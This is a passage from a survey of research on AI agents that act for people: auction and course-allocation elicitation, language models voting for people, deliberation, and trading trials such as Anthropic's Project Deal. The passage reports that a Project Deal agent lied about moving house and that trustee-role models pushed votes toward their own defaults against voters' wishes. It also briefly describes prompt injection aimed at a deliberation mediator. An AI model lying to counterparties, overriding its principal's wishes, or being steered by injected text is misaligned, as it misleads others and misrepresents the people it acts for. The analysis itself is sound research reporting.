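Guesses speed up the early rounds but can prevent an exact result, so Huang and colleagues built a hybrid agent. It uses the language model for ten rounds and then switches to the fixed procedure, while its old guesses shrink by 5% a round. Its divisions improved quickly at first and still reached the best one in the end. The hybrid needed about ten more interactions than the fixed procedure to learn a person's values exactly.

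One reason the size of the advantage is uncertain is that language models also played the bidders. The 27 bidders, in groups of three, bid on six items such as tablets, jams or bicycles. The same model, GPT-4o mini, wrote each bidder's description, worked out the bidder's "true" values from it, and ran the agents. One bidder, Cecilia, wants a $120 stylus for digital art and values a certain tablet at $600. To value that tablet with an older stylus, the model added $80 for the stylus, then took 10% off the whole bundle because the stylus wasn't the better one. The total was $612, which implies that the older stylus adds only $12. A person would probably not reason like that, but another copy of the model might well produce a similar value.

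Counting interactions also makes the open question look more efficient than it is, because a single answer could supply several values. One example asked which electronics the bidder wanted and the maximum bid for them. The fixed procedure also dates from 2004. The method in *Prices, Bids, Values* (Soumalias, Heiss and colleagues, 2024) combines value and demand queries with machine learning but no language model, and it needed up to 58% fewer queries than the best earlier method. Huang and colleagues did not compare their agents with that kind of system. Their agents also estimate every bundle separately, which is feasible for the 64 bundles in the experiment but not for a million.

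### What real students reported

The best evidence from real people comes from course allocation, where universities assign schedules without charging money for places. The Wharton business school was considering a system that gives students nearly equal budgets of artificial money and looks for prices at which demand roughly matches the available places. Each student then gets the best schedule she can afford, judged by the preferences she reported. There may be hundreds of millions of possible schedules, so instead of ranking them, she enters a value from 0 to 100 for each course. She can also enter an adjustment for any pair of courses she especially wants, or doesn't want, to take together.

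In *Can Agents "Report Their Types"?*, Budish and Kessler (2016) asked Wharton students to report their preferences over real courses by putting numbers on them. The researchers could not look up the students' true preferences, so they also asked the students which of two schedules they preferred. They assumed that people can answer this question accurately even if they struggle to put numbers on courses.

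The students entered values on the form for about half of the 25 courses. They made 1.08 pairwise adjustments on average, out of a possible 300, and at least half the students made no more than one. When students compared the schedule they had received with other schedules, their answers matched the preferences they had reported 84% of the time. The later journal version, *Can Market Participants Report Their Preferences Accurately (Enough)?*, adds that students had more trouble stating how much they liked something than which of two things they liked more.

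The new system did better than Wharton's existing auction on every measure of efficiency and fairness, although some differences were not statistically significant. Budish and Kessler concluded that students reported their preferences accurately enough for the system to work, but that mistakes removed much of its potential advantage. The students had no stake in the outcome, so some mistakes may have been due to carelessness.

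Wharton adopted the system in 2013 under the name Course Match. The share of surveyed students who called course allocation effective rose from 24% in the last year of the old auction to 53% in the first year of the new system. The whole mechanism changed, so the rise can't be attributed to the reporting form alone. Budish disclosed that he later became a director and part-owner of a company that Wharton set up based on the technology.

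### Correcting the form with a few questions

*Machine Learning-Powered Course Allocation* (Soumalias, Zamanlooy and colleagues, 2022) proposed keeping the form and adding follow-up questions. A neural network first uses a student's entries to predict her value for every schedule. The student then chooses between two promising, affordable schedules, and the system retrains the network on her answer and selects the next question.

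The worked example uses addition in place of a neural network. A student wants two courses and can afford any pair except courses 1 and 2.

| | Course 1 | Course 2 | Course 3 | Course 4 | Schedule chosen | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 85 | 70 | 50 | 40 | 1 and 3 | 135 |
| Her entries | 75 | 77 | 42 | 45 | 2 and 4 | 110 |
| She prefers 1 and 4 to 2 and 4 | 80 | 72 | 42 | 45 | 1 and 4 | 125 |
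| She prefers 1 and 3 to 1 and 4 | 80 | 72 | 47 | 40 | 1 and 3 | 135 |

After two answers, the system finds her best schedule, although most of its estimates are still wrong. It only needs to rank the best affordable schedule first.

For the main test, Soumalias and colleagues simulated groups of 100 students who made reporting mistakes like those at Wharton. In the next table, a score of 100 is the average value of students' schedules when the system knows their full preferences.

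| Information available to the system | Average student | Worst-off student |
|---|---|---|
| Form with typical mistakes | 79.3 | 41.5 |
| The same, plus 10 random questions | 79.9 | 42.2 |
| The same, plus 10 chosen questions | 87.6 | 52.2 |
| The same, plus 20 chosen questions | 90.2 | 55.1 |
| Form without mistakes | 98.8 | 72.7 |

Ten well-chosen questions made up for about two fifths of the average student's loss from the mistakes, while ten random ones made up for almost none of it. The main simulations assumed that students answer every comparison correctly. When only one student used the extra questions, that student preferred the resulting schedule in 78.5% of cases and the one they would have had without the questions in 10.4%.

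The choice of questions matters in school choice too. *The Attention Cost of Stable Matching* (2026) reuses preferences from an earlier laboratory experiment and simulates truthful answers. For one set of preferences, top trading cycles needed 242 comparisons on average when the questions followed the mechanism's steps, compared with 462 to learn everyone's full ranking. But the best order depends on the mechanism. With deferred acceptance and another set of preferences, an ordinary sorting procedure that stopped once it had enough information needed fewer comparisons than questions that followed the mechanism's steps.

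### One paragraph, 300 answers

Students may not want to answer even twenty questions. In *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment*, Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues (2025) let a language model answer them instead. The student fills in the form and writes one paragraph, which might say that she wants her classes close together to get a day off, or that two courses cover the same ground. The model then answers about 300 comparison questions. Before each answer, it lists the courses in both schedules and checks them against her stated preferences, including which courses go well together and which overlap. With this routine, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, chose the schedule the student would have preferred 72% of the time, compared with 60% without it.

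The resulting schedules were worth 19.3% more to simulated students than those based on the form alone, and 74% of students were better off. In the same simulation, twenty answers from the student herself increased the value by 14.2%. The model was much less reliable than the student was assumed to be, but it answered fifteen times as many questions, and the researchers trained the preference network with a method that tolerates wrong answers.

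There is a limit to how far quantity can make up for accuracy. Soumalias and colleagues replaced the language model with a program that gave wrong answers at a fixed rate:

| Correct answers | Change in schedule value | Students better off |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | +26.5% | 84.5% |
| 65% | +18.0% | 71.9% |
| 60% | +4.3% | 52.9% |
| 55% | −14.2% | 26.1% |

The researchers also proved that a student's true preferences fit the training data best whenever more than half the answers are correct. The last row shows that this does not guarantee a good schedule after a few hundred answers.

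The program, whose mistakes were independent of one another, did better at 70% accuracy than the language model did at 72%. The uncertainty ranges overlap slightly, so the difference may be due to chance. But a language model that misreads one sentence in a paragraph can repeat the error in every question that depends on that sentence, and such errors don't cancel out.

This experiment did not involve real students either. A language model wrote the paragraphs from complete lists of numerical values, so they probably contained more usable detail than a busy student would provide. Every course also had unlimited places, so the 19.3% gain measures how well the system learned preferences, not how well it allocated scarce seats. The gain also depended on how badly the simulated students filled in the form. When the researchers halved the settings that control mistakes, it fell to 3.9%, which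 is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

### How elicitation can go wrong

An agent's question can suggest an answer. In one example from Huang and colleagues' experiment, the agent asked how much the bidder would spend "on all three scooters and all three bikes". The simulated bidder, which had a written description of its tastes, replied that it wanted two of the bikes and no scooters. A person who had come to look at bikes, with no such description, might have named a price for all six items. Huang and colleagues did not vary the wording of the questions to measure this effect.

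The person may also have no settled value to report. Lahaie and Parkes noted that bidders can find it hard to value even a single bundle. The simulated bidders and students all had complete preferences from the start, so the simulations could measure only how well an agent recovers existing values. Budish and Kessler studied real people, but they treated the students' choices between schedules as their true preferences. If a student formed a preference only when she saw two schedules side by side, this method would record it as one she already had.

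When the model fills a gap in a person's description, it relies on what similar people usually want. Huang and colleagues checked their simulated bidders by giving the same descriptions to Gemini 1.5 Flash, which produced broadly similar values. This suggests that models from two companies fill gaps in similar ways, but not that a real Cecilia would agree with either. People with unusual tastes have the most to lose from such guesses. About a quarter of the simulated students got a worse schedule when a model answered for them, but a simulation can't establish whether real students with unusual tastes would be more likely to be in that group.

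An agent that learns what its principal wants also holds her private information. Lahaie and Parkes wanted auctions to elicit as little information as possible, partly because a bidder's values are useful to her competitors. The language-model agents, by contrast, keep a transcript of every conversation, which may reveal why Ruth wants something as well as what she would pay for it, and they send the auctioneer estimates for bundles she never discussed. An operator that runs both the agent and the auction could use all of this to raise the price she pays. The published designs focus on speed and accuracy, and none of these experiments tested whether an agent could keep such information from the auctioneer or a rival.

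### The assumption of honest answers

All these simulations assume that the principal answers honestly, although she may have an incentive to misreport to her agent. Lahaie and Parkes explicitly set incentives aside. Soumalias and colleagues argue that in course allocation with many students, honest reporting is approximately optimal for each student because one student's report hardly affects the prices.

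That argument doesn't apply to the auction of the lamp and shade, where Ruth pays her agent's bid, as in a first-price auction. If she had halved every value she gave her agent, she would have got the same lamp for 3 euros instead of 6. Huang and colleagues suggest that free-form conversation may discourage lying, since it is hard even to define a profitable lie. This is plausible when Ruth describes her taste in lamps and can't predict how the model will interpret it, but less so when the agent asks for her maximum bid, because she can name a lower number.

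## Experiments on votes cast by language models for people

An agent that votes on Ruth's behalf needs her opinion on questions she may never have considered. Researchers test such agents by giving a language model some facts about a person, or some of her past votes, and having it vote on a question that she answered separately. They then compare its vote with hers. Most of these experiments use the votes of real people, unlike the simulations of bidders and students in the previous section.

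### Right about each person or right about the group

Suppose 100 residents vote on closing a street to cars, and 52 are in favour. The table compares their own votes with those of two imaginary sets of agents.

| Who votes | For | Against | Votes that match the resident's own | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The residents | 52 | 48 | – | Street closes |
| Agents that misread three supporters | 49 | 51 | 97% | Street stays open |
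| Agents that hand out 52 votes in favour at random | 52 | 48 | About 50% | Street closes |

Agents that almost always vote as their principals would can still get the result of a close vote wrong if their errors all favor the same side. A correct group result is also not evidence that any particular person's agent understood her. A pollster may care only about the group result, but a principal who delegates her vote also has reason to care whether her agent understood her.

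### Choices between two policies

The food charity mentioned earlier used a system called WeBuildAI to cast votes for people without a language model. The system's models predicted about 90% of people's comparisons correctly, where guessing would get 50%. But every decision was about who should get a food donation, and policy proposals vary much more than those decisions did.

*Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, 2024) uses data from a website where volunteers chose between pairs of policies during Brazil's 2022 presential election. The 67 policies came from the programmes of the two main candidates, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. The 267 participants made 8,719 choices, or about 33 each out of 2,211 possible pairs. The researchers fine-tuned (further trained) six language models on the choices of half the participants.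 The models then predicted the other half's choices from short descriptions of their age, sex, education, location and political leaning.

LLaMA-2 7B correctly predicted which of two policies a participant preferred 76.7% of the time, GPT-3.5 Turbo 70.4%, and Mistral 7B and Falcon 7B about 69%. BERT, an older and smaller model, got 50.8%, no better than guessing. A more demanding baseline is a party rule, which assumes that people on the left always prefer Lula's policies and people on the right always prefer Bolsonaro's. The language models beat this rule in 21 of 24 comparisons. When left-wing participants chose a policy from Lula's programme, the rule was right 71% of the time and every model at least 80%. The rule made no prediction when both policies came from the same candidate, but the models were still right in 65% to 77% of these cases.

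So the models had learned something beyond party lines. But they had only descriptions of the people they were tested on, so two people with the same description would get the same votes. Ruth's own agent would usually have more information about her than such a description contains.

For the group result, Gudiño and colleagues calculated each policy's win rate, the share of its pairings that it won. The win rates from a random 5% of participants, about 13 people, explained about 30% of the variation in the win rates from all 267. When a model trained on those 13 added predicted votes for a fifth of the remaining participants, the figure rose to about 75%. With a 25% sample, predicted votes added only 7 to 10 percentage points. The volunteers were not a representative sample of Brazilians, so these results do not estimate what the country wanted.

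### Choosing five projects out of 24

In participatory budgeting, residents vote on how to spend part of a public budget. In *LLM Voting*, Yang, Dailisan and colleagues (2024) used the ballots of 180 university students in Zurich who had divided an imaginary 60,000 Swiss francs among 24 city projects. GPT-4 Turbo and LLaMA-2 70B then filled in ballots for the same students, with and without survey facts about each one. These facts included the student's district, interest in culture, nature and transport, and concern about a project's cost.

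The researchers compared pairs of five-project ballots by dividing the number of projects on both ballots by the number on at least one. Identical ballots score 1, and two random ballots would score about 0.13 on average. The last column of the table shows the approximate share of project pairs that two group rankings put in the same order, converted from the study's measure of agreement. Chance would give 50%.

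| Model | Facts about the student | Match with her own ballot | Pairs in the same order, whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | No | 0.18 | 70% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Yes | 0.30 | 77% |
| LLaMA-2 70B | No | 0.14 | 48% |
| LLaMA-2 70B | Yes | 0.21 | 56% |

The best agents typically agreed with their students on about two projects out of five, but the agents' combined votes came reasonably close to the group's ranking. Without facts about individual students, GPT-4 Turbo strongly favoured transport projects, perhaps because of a stereotype about what students want. Adding the facts reduced this bias but led the agents to favour projects in a student's own district and favourite category too much. Students gave these projects nearly half of their votes, and the GPT-4 agents gave them even more. Yang and colleagues suggest that the students were also thinking of other people, which a list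 of personal interests doesn't capture.

Having the models reason about their preferences before voting did not make the ballots more accurate. The agents also varied less than the students. When they could approve any number of projects, students chose between 2 and all 24, while half of the GPT-4 agents chose five or fewer. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, made the ballots much more varied and the group ranking only slightly less accurate. But random variety doesn't bring an individual ballot closer to the student's own.

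### Voting rules that absorb errors

In *Generative AI voting*, Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024) had language models cast more than 50,000 ballots in 363 elections, based on data from three US national elections and a 2023 participatory budget in Aarau, Switzerland. They compared options in pairs to measure how consistent the models' choices were with people's. Individual consistency averaged 84.5% in the US elections, which had only two options. In Aarau it was 5.7% for the real vote and 28% for a hypothetical vote held beforehand. A conventional machine-learning model did slightly better than the language models, whose advantage in this task is therefore convenience.

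The group results in Aarau were much more accurate than the individual ballots, especially under some voting rules. The usual rule, called greedy, funds projects in order, starting with the one that got the most votes, for as long as the budget allows. The method of equal shares divides the budget equally among the voters and funds a project if its supporters can pay for it from their shares.

Suppose ten residents have 1,000 euros to spend. Six of them support both a football pitch and a skate ramp, which cost 400 euros each. The other four support a garden, which costs 300 euros. Ties go to the project that comes first in the alphabet.

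| Ballots | Greedy | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| The residents' own | Football pitch, skate ramp | Football pitch, garden |
| Agents', with two sports fans misread as gardeners | Football pitch, garden | Football pitch, garden |

Under equal shares, the six sports fans have 600 euros between them, so they can afford the pitch but not the ramp as well. The four gardeners have 400, enough for the garden. After the two errors, the agents of the remaining four sports fans still have exactly 400 euros for the pitch, so the result stays the same, whereas greedy drops the ramp and funds the garden instead. A third error would leave too little money for the pitch under equal shares.

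In Majumdar and colleagues' experiments, the consistency of group results averaged 69.9% under equal shares and Phragmén's rule, another method that aims at proportional representation. This was 31.6% higher than under the greedy method. Equal shares funds more projects, which explains part of the difference, but its consistency was still 22.8% higher when the researchers counted the same number of winners.

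These results are good evidence for choosing a proportional rule, but weaker evidence that the agents understood the voters. Equal shares gives stable results even without agents. When 80% of Aarau's voters were left out, 84% of the winning projects still won, because cheap projects need little support. For the same reason, the winners may change little even when agents predict thousands of ballots badly.

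The researchers also had models vote only for people likely to abstain, such as those with little political engagement or poor digital skills. Under equal shares, this restored up to 50% more of the lost agreement than having models vote for randomly chosen absentees. All of these people had actually voted, so the researchers could check the result. People who never vote may be harder to predict.

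A ballot format that suits people may not suit their agents. In Zurich, GPT-4 Turbo's group rankings were most consistent with its other results when each agent distributed 10 points among projects, while students were most consistent when they ranked the projects. LLaMA-2 often handed out more than the 10 points allowed.

### Agents that argue before the group decides

Many groups discuss a question before they settle it, so an agent may have to write opinions as well as vote. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, studied this with data from British groups of three to five people. Each group received a political question, such as whether to adopt a universal basic income, and went through four steps:

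1. Each person wrote an opinion.
2. A language model acting as mediator combined the opinions into a draft statement.
3. Each person wrote a critique of the draft.
4. The mediator revised the statement.

The researchers fine-tuned models to write the opinions and critiques in place of particular people, and concluded that training such representatives is feasible. They also proposed that a good representative should lead the decision process to outcomes worth as much to the participants, on average, as those that would follow if the person it represents took part. It need not reproduce that person's exact words.

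This definition sensibly ignores differences in style that don't affect the result, but it can hide errors if all the agents are judged together. If Ruth's agent argues as Tom would and Tom's argues as Ruth would, a mediator that treats everyone alike will produce the same statement as if Ruth and Tom had argued for themselves, although both agents misrepresent the people they act for. Replacing one person at a time with their agent would expose the error.

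*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) extends the idea to political parties. Gudiño-Rosero builds agents for Swiss lawmakers from their parliamentary records, lets those of each party deliberate, and examines whether the resulting statements cover more of the party's internal views than its official communications do. The accuracy of such a system is harder to measure than that of Ruth's agent because a party has no single vote of its own to check it against. The dissertation also studies prompt injection, in which a participant writes text designed to make the model favour some opinions or suppress others. Unlike a false ballot, which changes one vote, a successful injection could change how the model treats everybody's contribution.

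*Habermolt* (2026) presents a public platform where agents deliberate for their users. Joseph Low and Oscar Duys built the platform during a research fellowship, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*. Its design addresses how the group's statement should change when users change their minds, which an experiment with a single round of votes can't test.

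### Delegates and trustees

The experiments on individual votes measure an agent's success by how often it votes as the person it represents would. Political theorists call a representative with this aim a delegate. A trustee instead votes for what they think is in people's interest, even if it goes against those people's stated wishes. Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared the two roles in *From Delegates to Trustees*, using GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku.

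GPT-4o first wrote biographies of 100 imaginary Americans. The models then voted for them on ten contested topics, such as immigration and abortion, and on five where experts largely agree, such as vaccination and free trade. Each topic appeared as two opposing proposals. As a delegate, a model predicted how the person would vote. As a trustee, it scored how good a yes and a no would be for that person, from 0 to 100, in the short and the long term. A formula then chose the option with the higher total:

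total = w × short-term score + (1 − w) × long-term score

Here w is the weight on the short term. Another version of the test used scores for six five-year periods.

One of the imaginary voters, Maria, is a Republican who cares for her elderly parents. As her delegate, Claude voted against universal healthcare because of her political views. As her trustee, it gave a yes vote 55 points for the short term and 70 for the long term, and a no vote 75 and 50. Somebody other than Maria chose the weight w for the short term, which leaves 1 − w for the long term. The totals are 70 − 15w for yes and 50 + 25w for no, so the trustee votes yes if w is below 0.5 and no if it is above.

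The next table shows how often votes on the contested topics matched the model's default, meaning the answer it gave when it was not acting for anyone. These defaults were more often liberal than conservative.

| | Delegate | Trustee focused on the long term |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |
| Republican voters | 19% | 62% |
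| Independent voters | 78% | 81% |
| Democratic voters | 92% | 86% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

Trustees departed furthest from voters' predicted votes when the voters were Republican or poorer. For example, average support for more immigration rose from 59% under delegates to 92% under trustees. On topics where experts agree, most trustees also voted closer to the experts' view. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from about 75% to nearly 100%, and agreement with experts in votes cast for Republicans rose from 68% to 87%. Fulay and colleagues conclude that designers face a trade-off, because a trustee may cast better-informed votes but brings in more of the model's own bias.

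The evidence for better-informed votes is weaker than the evidence for bias. The models' defaults already matched the experts on nearly all of the consensus questions, so a trustee that merely moved towards its default would also have moved towards the experts. The experiment can't separate this explanation from better-informed voting. Some of the scores were also unreliable. For example, GPT-4o mini, acting as a trustee, voted to raise tariffs on behalf of 97% of the voters and to keep tariffs low on behalf of all of them.

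The method also counts only benefits to the voter. Another imaginary Republican, Margaret, is in poor health and supports her family. Her delegate voted against a state pension for everyone over 65 because she believes in self-reliance, while her trustee voted for it because she would receive the money. If she opposes the pension on principle, the trustee treats this as a mistake about her interests. A real voter like Margaret who knew how the trustee worked would have a reason to misreport her circumstances, for example by describing herself as rich and healthy.

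Because the voters were imaginary, the study can't show how accurately the delegates voted or whether the trustees served anyone well. It does provide evidence that the choice of role can change votes substantially, so an operator that switches its agents from delegate to trustee should tell the people they represent.

### AI representatives for shareholders

People who own shares through a mutual fund usually leave the voting to the fund's manager. Some large managers now let investors pick a ready-made voting policy, but in a pilot by Vanguard only 2% of eligible small investors did so. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving each investor an agent that learns her views and votes on every proposal. The paper presents a design and a research agenda but no tests of such agents.

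In the proposed system, each agent estimates the probability that its investor would support a proposal, and the fund weights the estimates by the amount invested. Suppose Ruth owns 60% of a small fund, Tom 30% and Ines 10%, and their agents estimate probabilities of 55%, 20% and 90%. The weighted average is 48%, so if the fund votes all its shares with the majority, it votes no. If each agent first rounds its estimate to a yes or no, Ruth and Ines count as supporters with 70% of the fund, and it votes yes. The system allows either method. Averaging the estimates takes account of how unsure the agents are, while rounding them first is more like an ordinary vote.

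Investors would answer questions when they join and could correct their agent later. Fulay, Demir and colleagues also want future agents to predict how an investor would vote if she had more time and knowledge. That would make the agent partly a trustee and expose it to the drift towards a model's default described above. The researchers suggest first comparing the agents' votes with investors' real votes on existing proposals, then running pilots with fund managers. It is still unclear who would be legally responsible if an agent misrepresented an investor.

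An alternative is an assembly of about 150 randomly chosen investors who discuss the issues and write guidelines for the fund. Its members can learn from experts and from each other, but few investors take part. Agents that each act for one investor could represent everyone, though it is unknown whether they could reproduce what people learn from discussion.

### Objections to voting by prediction

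Even if a model predicts Ruth's vote correctly, she has not cast that vote herself. Majumdar and colleagues accept that a model can't replicate how people decide, and would not have agents vote for people who abstain on purpose. Gudiño and colleagues answer that each citizen would control her own agent, unlike the AI politicians that have run for office. One of those, the "AI Mayor" of Tama near Tokyo, received 4,013 votes in 2018 and 516 in 2022. Personal control is a good answer if Ruth can see and change a vote before it counts, but checking every vote would use up much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

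Agents may also serve some groups worse than others. All six models in the Brazilian study predicted the choices of left-wing participants better than those of conservatives and centrists, and graduates' choices better than other people's, even with balanced training data. These gaps can change the result of a yes-or-no vote, because each error moves a vote from one side to the other. Suppose 100 left-wing voters all support a proposal and 100 conservatives all oppose it. If agents are right about 80% of the left-wing voters and 70% of the conservatives, the proposal wins 110 to 90 instead of tying.

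Fulay, Demir and colleagues suggest collecting richer information, and cite a study in which long interviews made predictions more accurate and less biased. Such interviews would probably help the people who sit for them, but those with the least time for politics, whom agents are meant to help, may be the least likely to take part.

The order in which options are listed can change a model's vote. Before fine-tuning, the models in the Brazilian study always chose whichever policy came first. Gudiño and colleagues therefore trained them on both orders, but in some cases fewer than 70% of the answers stayed the same when the order changed. In Zurich, when the project list was reversed, only about 40% of pairs kept their order in LLaMA-2's group ranking. Each agent still gave a convincing reason for its ballot, so a student who read her agent's explanation would not have noticed the effect.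 An operator can ask every question in both orders and refer contradictory answers to the principal. Shuffling the list for each voter takes less work and evens out the effect on the group, but some individual votes will still depend on the random order.

If agents vote reliably, people may stop forming their own views and lose the ability to notice a bad vote. Fulay, Demir and colleagues reply that few small investors vote now, so agents would increase their influence, and explanations of surprising votes might get them more involved. That reply is weaker for national elections, where many people already follow the issues and vote. Majumdar and colleagues want agents that act for abstainers to bring them back to voting, which would make the agents unnecessary. None of these experiments followed people over time, so it is unknown which effect would be larger. But any agent needs its principal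 to keep forming views. If Ruth stops, her agent can only repeat her old opinions or, as in Chen and colleagues' model, use a default she never chose.

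## Market trials: agents that trade for people

In a market trial, people keep what their agents buy and pay the price their agents agreed to, so a mistake at any of the three links can leave them worse off. In a simulation, by contrast, an agent can misjudge a student's tastes without putting anyone in the wrong class. Trials so far range from thermostats that bid for electricity to language models that haggle over second-hand goods.

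### Thermostats that bid for electricity

An early trial took place on the Olympic Peninsula, west of Seattle, in 2006 and 2007. Hammerstrom, Ambrosio and colleagues (2007) describe it in *Pacific Northwest GridWise™ Testbed Demonstration Projects; Part I. Olympic Peninsula Project*. A feeder, the line that carries power to a neighbourhood, can overload if too many heaters run at once. The project used prices to prevent overloads, and coordinated homes, commercial buildings, municipal water pumps and several small generators. In a blog post, *Gridwise Olympic Peninsula Project Final Report*, Kiesling cites a count of 112 homes. Their thermostats, water heaters and clothes dryers could respond to the price.

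The market was a double auction, in which buyers and sellers both submit offers. *GridWise Olympic Peninsula Demonstration*, a page by PNNL, the national laboratory that ran the project, calls it the first retail market of its kind. The market set a new price every five minutes, or 288 times a day. Nobody could bid that often by hand, so a device turned each household's comfort setting into bids.

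A simple rule is enough for this. Suppose a thermostat bids 10 cents per kilowatt-hour when the room is at the desired temperature. For every degree below that, it adds 5 cents if the owner chose "comfort" and 2 cents if the owner chose "economy". Ruth, Tom and Ines all want 21 degrees, and the feeder can supply only two of their three heaters at once.

| Household | Setting | Room temperature | Bid |
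|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Comfort | 19 | 20 cents |
| Tom | Comfort | 20 | 15 cents |
| Ines | Economy | 19.5 | 13 cents |

At a price of 14 cents, only Ruth's and Tom's heaters run. Later, Ruth's room has reached 20 degrees and Tom's 20.5, while Ines's has cooled to 18. The bids are now 15 cents for Ruth, 12.50 for Tom and 16 for Ines, so Ines gets heat and Tom waits. All three rooms get some heat, but the feeder never has to supply all three heaters at once. Ruth would have little reason to misstate her comfort setting in a large market, as with course allocation among many students.

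Hammerstrom and colleagues report in *The Pacific Northwest Demand Response Market Demonstration* that price managed congestion effectively, that signals at five-minute intervals shifted demand, and that peak loads fell on the experimental feeder. Chassin and Kiesling (2008), in *Decentralized Coordination through Digital Technology, Dynamic Pricing, and Customer-Driven Control*, go further and argue that this kind of coordination can match or outperform central control by a utility. Both of them worked on the project, which received funding from the US Department of Energy and several utilities, so none of this is an independent assessment. The project also tested whether people save energy when they can monitor their own use, which makes it harder to tell how much the agents contributed.

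A few settings captured a household's preferences and an auction set the price, which made the agents' task easier. Agents that trade second-hand goods must learn much more about the people they act for, and usually have to negotiate the price as well.

### A week of haggling in San Francisco

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which the company's Claude models traded belongings for 69 of its employees. It ran for a week and worked as follows:

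1. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate.
2. The answers became the agent's instructions, and each agent received a budget of $100.
3. The agents posted items, made offers and closed deals in a channel on Slack, a workplace chat service. Nobody could intervene or approve a deal.
4. The employees met and exchanged the goods.

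The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. They bargained in ordinary language, with no set procedure. Participants were broadly satisfied, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

The short interviews left gaps. One employee's agent guessed his taste correctly but, without information about what he owned, bought him the same model of snowboard he already had. Another agent, arranging for someone to spend a day with a colleague's dog, falsely blamed a late reply on moving into a new place. Anthropic suspects that the model was imitating a person online. The lie did no harm here, but a false statement about a bicycle's brakes could leave the agent's principal with an angry buyer.

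### What a better model was worth

Anthropic secretly ran the market four times in parallel, with the same people and the same instructions.

| Market | Model behind each agent | Goods changed hands |
|---|---|---|
| A | Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model | Yes |
| B and C | Opus 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, with equal chances | No |
| D | Opus 4.5 | No |

Participants could watch markets A and B, but they didn't know which one was real or that the models differed. In markets B and C, participants were randomly assigned a model. This matters because people who choose an expensive agent may also own better things or care more about prices. Every market offered the same items, so Anthropic could compare prices for the same object. In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38 and Opus sold it to the same buyer for $65.

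The table gives the average effect of having Opus instead of Haiku. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect.

| Outcome | Effect of Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that an offered item sells | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
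| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |

The median price was $12 and the mean was $20.05. By these estimates, an item costs $5.13 more when Opus sells it to Haiku than when Haiku sells it to Opus, a difference of about a quarter of the mean price. In the real market, each person averaged about five deals, as buyer or seller. Someone with the weaker model would therefore have lost around $13 over a similar number of deals, not counting any trades the agent failed to make.

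The price effects are less certain than the effect on the number of deals, because only items that sold have a price and the agents chose their own trading partners. Anthropic notes that the estimates could be too high if Opus was better at finding good opportunities. Among 44 items that sold in both mixed markets, but with a different model as the seller each time, the price gap was $3.64.

The negotiating style people requested mattered much less. Some wanted a friendly agent, and others told theirs to open with very low offers. Sellers who wanted aggressive bargaining received about $6 more per item, but they had also asked for about $26 more in their interviews. Once Anthropic accounted for that, the difference shrank to about $1 and was not statistically significant. Aggressive buyers did not pay less, and aggressive sellers were not significantly more likely to sell. The small effect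 of style was probably not due to agents ignoring their instructions, since one agent told to talk like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck did so throughout.

Participants chose these styles themselves rather than being randomly assigned to them, so other differences between participants could have affected this comparison. Anthropic also says its finding is in some tension with research by Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), in which the way people prompted their agents did affect the results.

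### Why the losing side may not notice

After the trading, participants rated the fairness of individual deals on a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 as neutral. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. People were slightly more satisfied with deals made by Opus, but the difference was not statistically significant. Twenty-eight participants had an Opus agent in one mixed market and a Haiku agent in the other. When they ranked the results without knowing which model had produced them, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 preferred the Haiku result.

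Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model didn't seem to notice their disadvantage, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the price gap. With only 28 people, the result would have been statistically significant only if at least 20 preferred Opus, so the test could easily have missed a moderate preference. An average fairness rating near the middle of the scale can also hide deals that people found unfair in opposite directions.

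A more general reason to expect that people won't notice a worse deal is that they see only the deal their own agent made. Suppose Ruth would sell her bicycle for anything above $30, and Tom would pay up to $80. Both would be better off trading at $38 or $65 than not trading. If Ruth's agent accepts $38, she sees that she got more than her minimum, but not that another agent would have got her $27 more. Participants in Project Deal saw the results of all four markets before they ranked them, which is more than a customer would see in a real market.

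Standard measures of efficiency don't capture this loss either, because they count only the total value a trade creates. The bicycle is worth $50 more to Tom than to Ruth, so the trade creates $50 of value at either price. The weaker agent only changes how they split it, which moves money from one principal to the other.

An agent's skill matters less in a formal auction. In a second-price auction, a simple agent that bids its principal's true value does as well as the most skilful one. In bargaining, no single honest bid protects a principal from a more skilful opponent, and researchers have no correct bid to measure an agent's errors against.

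Project Deal was a pilot in which volunteers from one company received $100 to spend and traded with colleagues. One participant told Claude it was important to come across as nice and not as a haggler. Anthropic built all the agents, ran the market and analysed the results, and it didn't make the market especially competitive or hostile. The price gap may be quite different among strangers, with more expensive goods or with agents from rival companies.

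### Trading books for strangers' tastes

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026) describes a more controlled sequel. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read. Their agents traded the books on an open trading floor. According to Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, a French news report, 201 employees took part.

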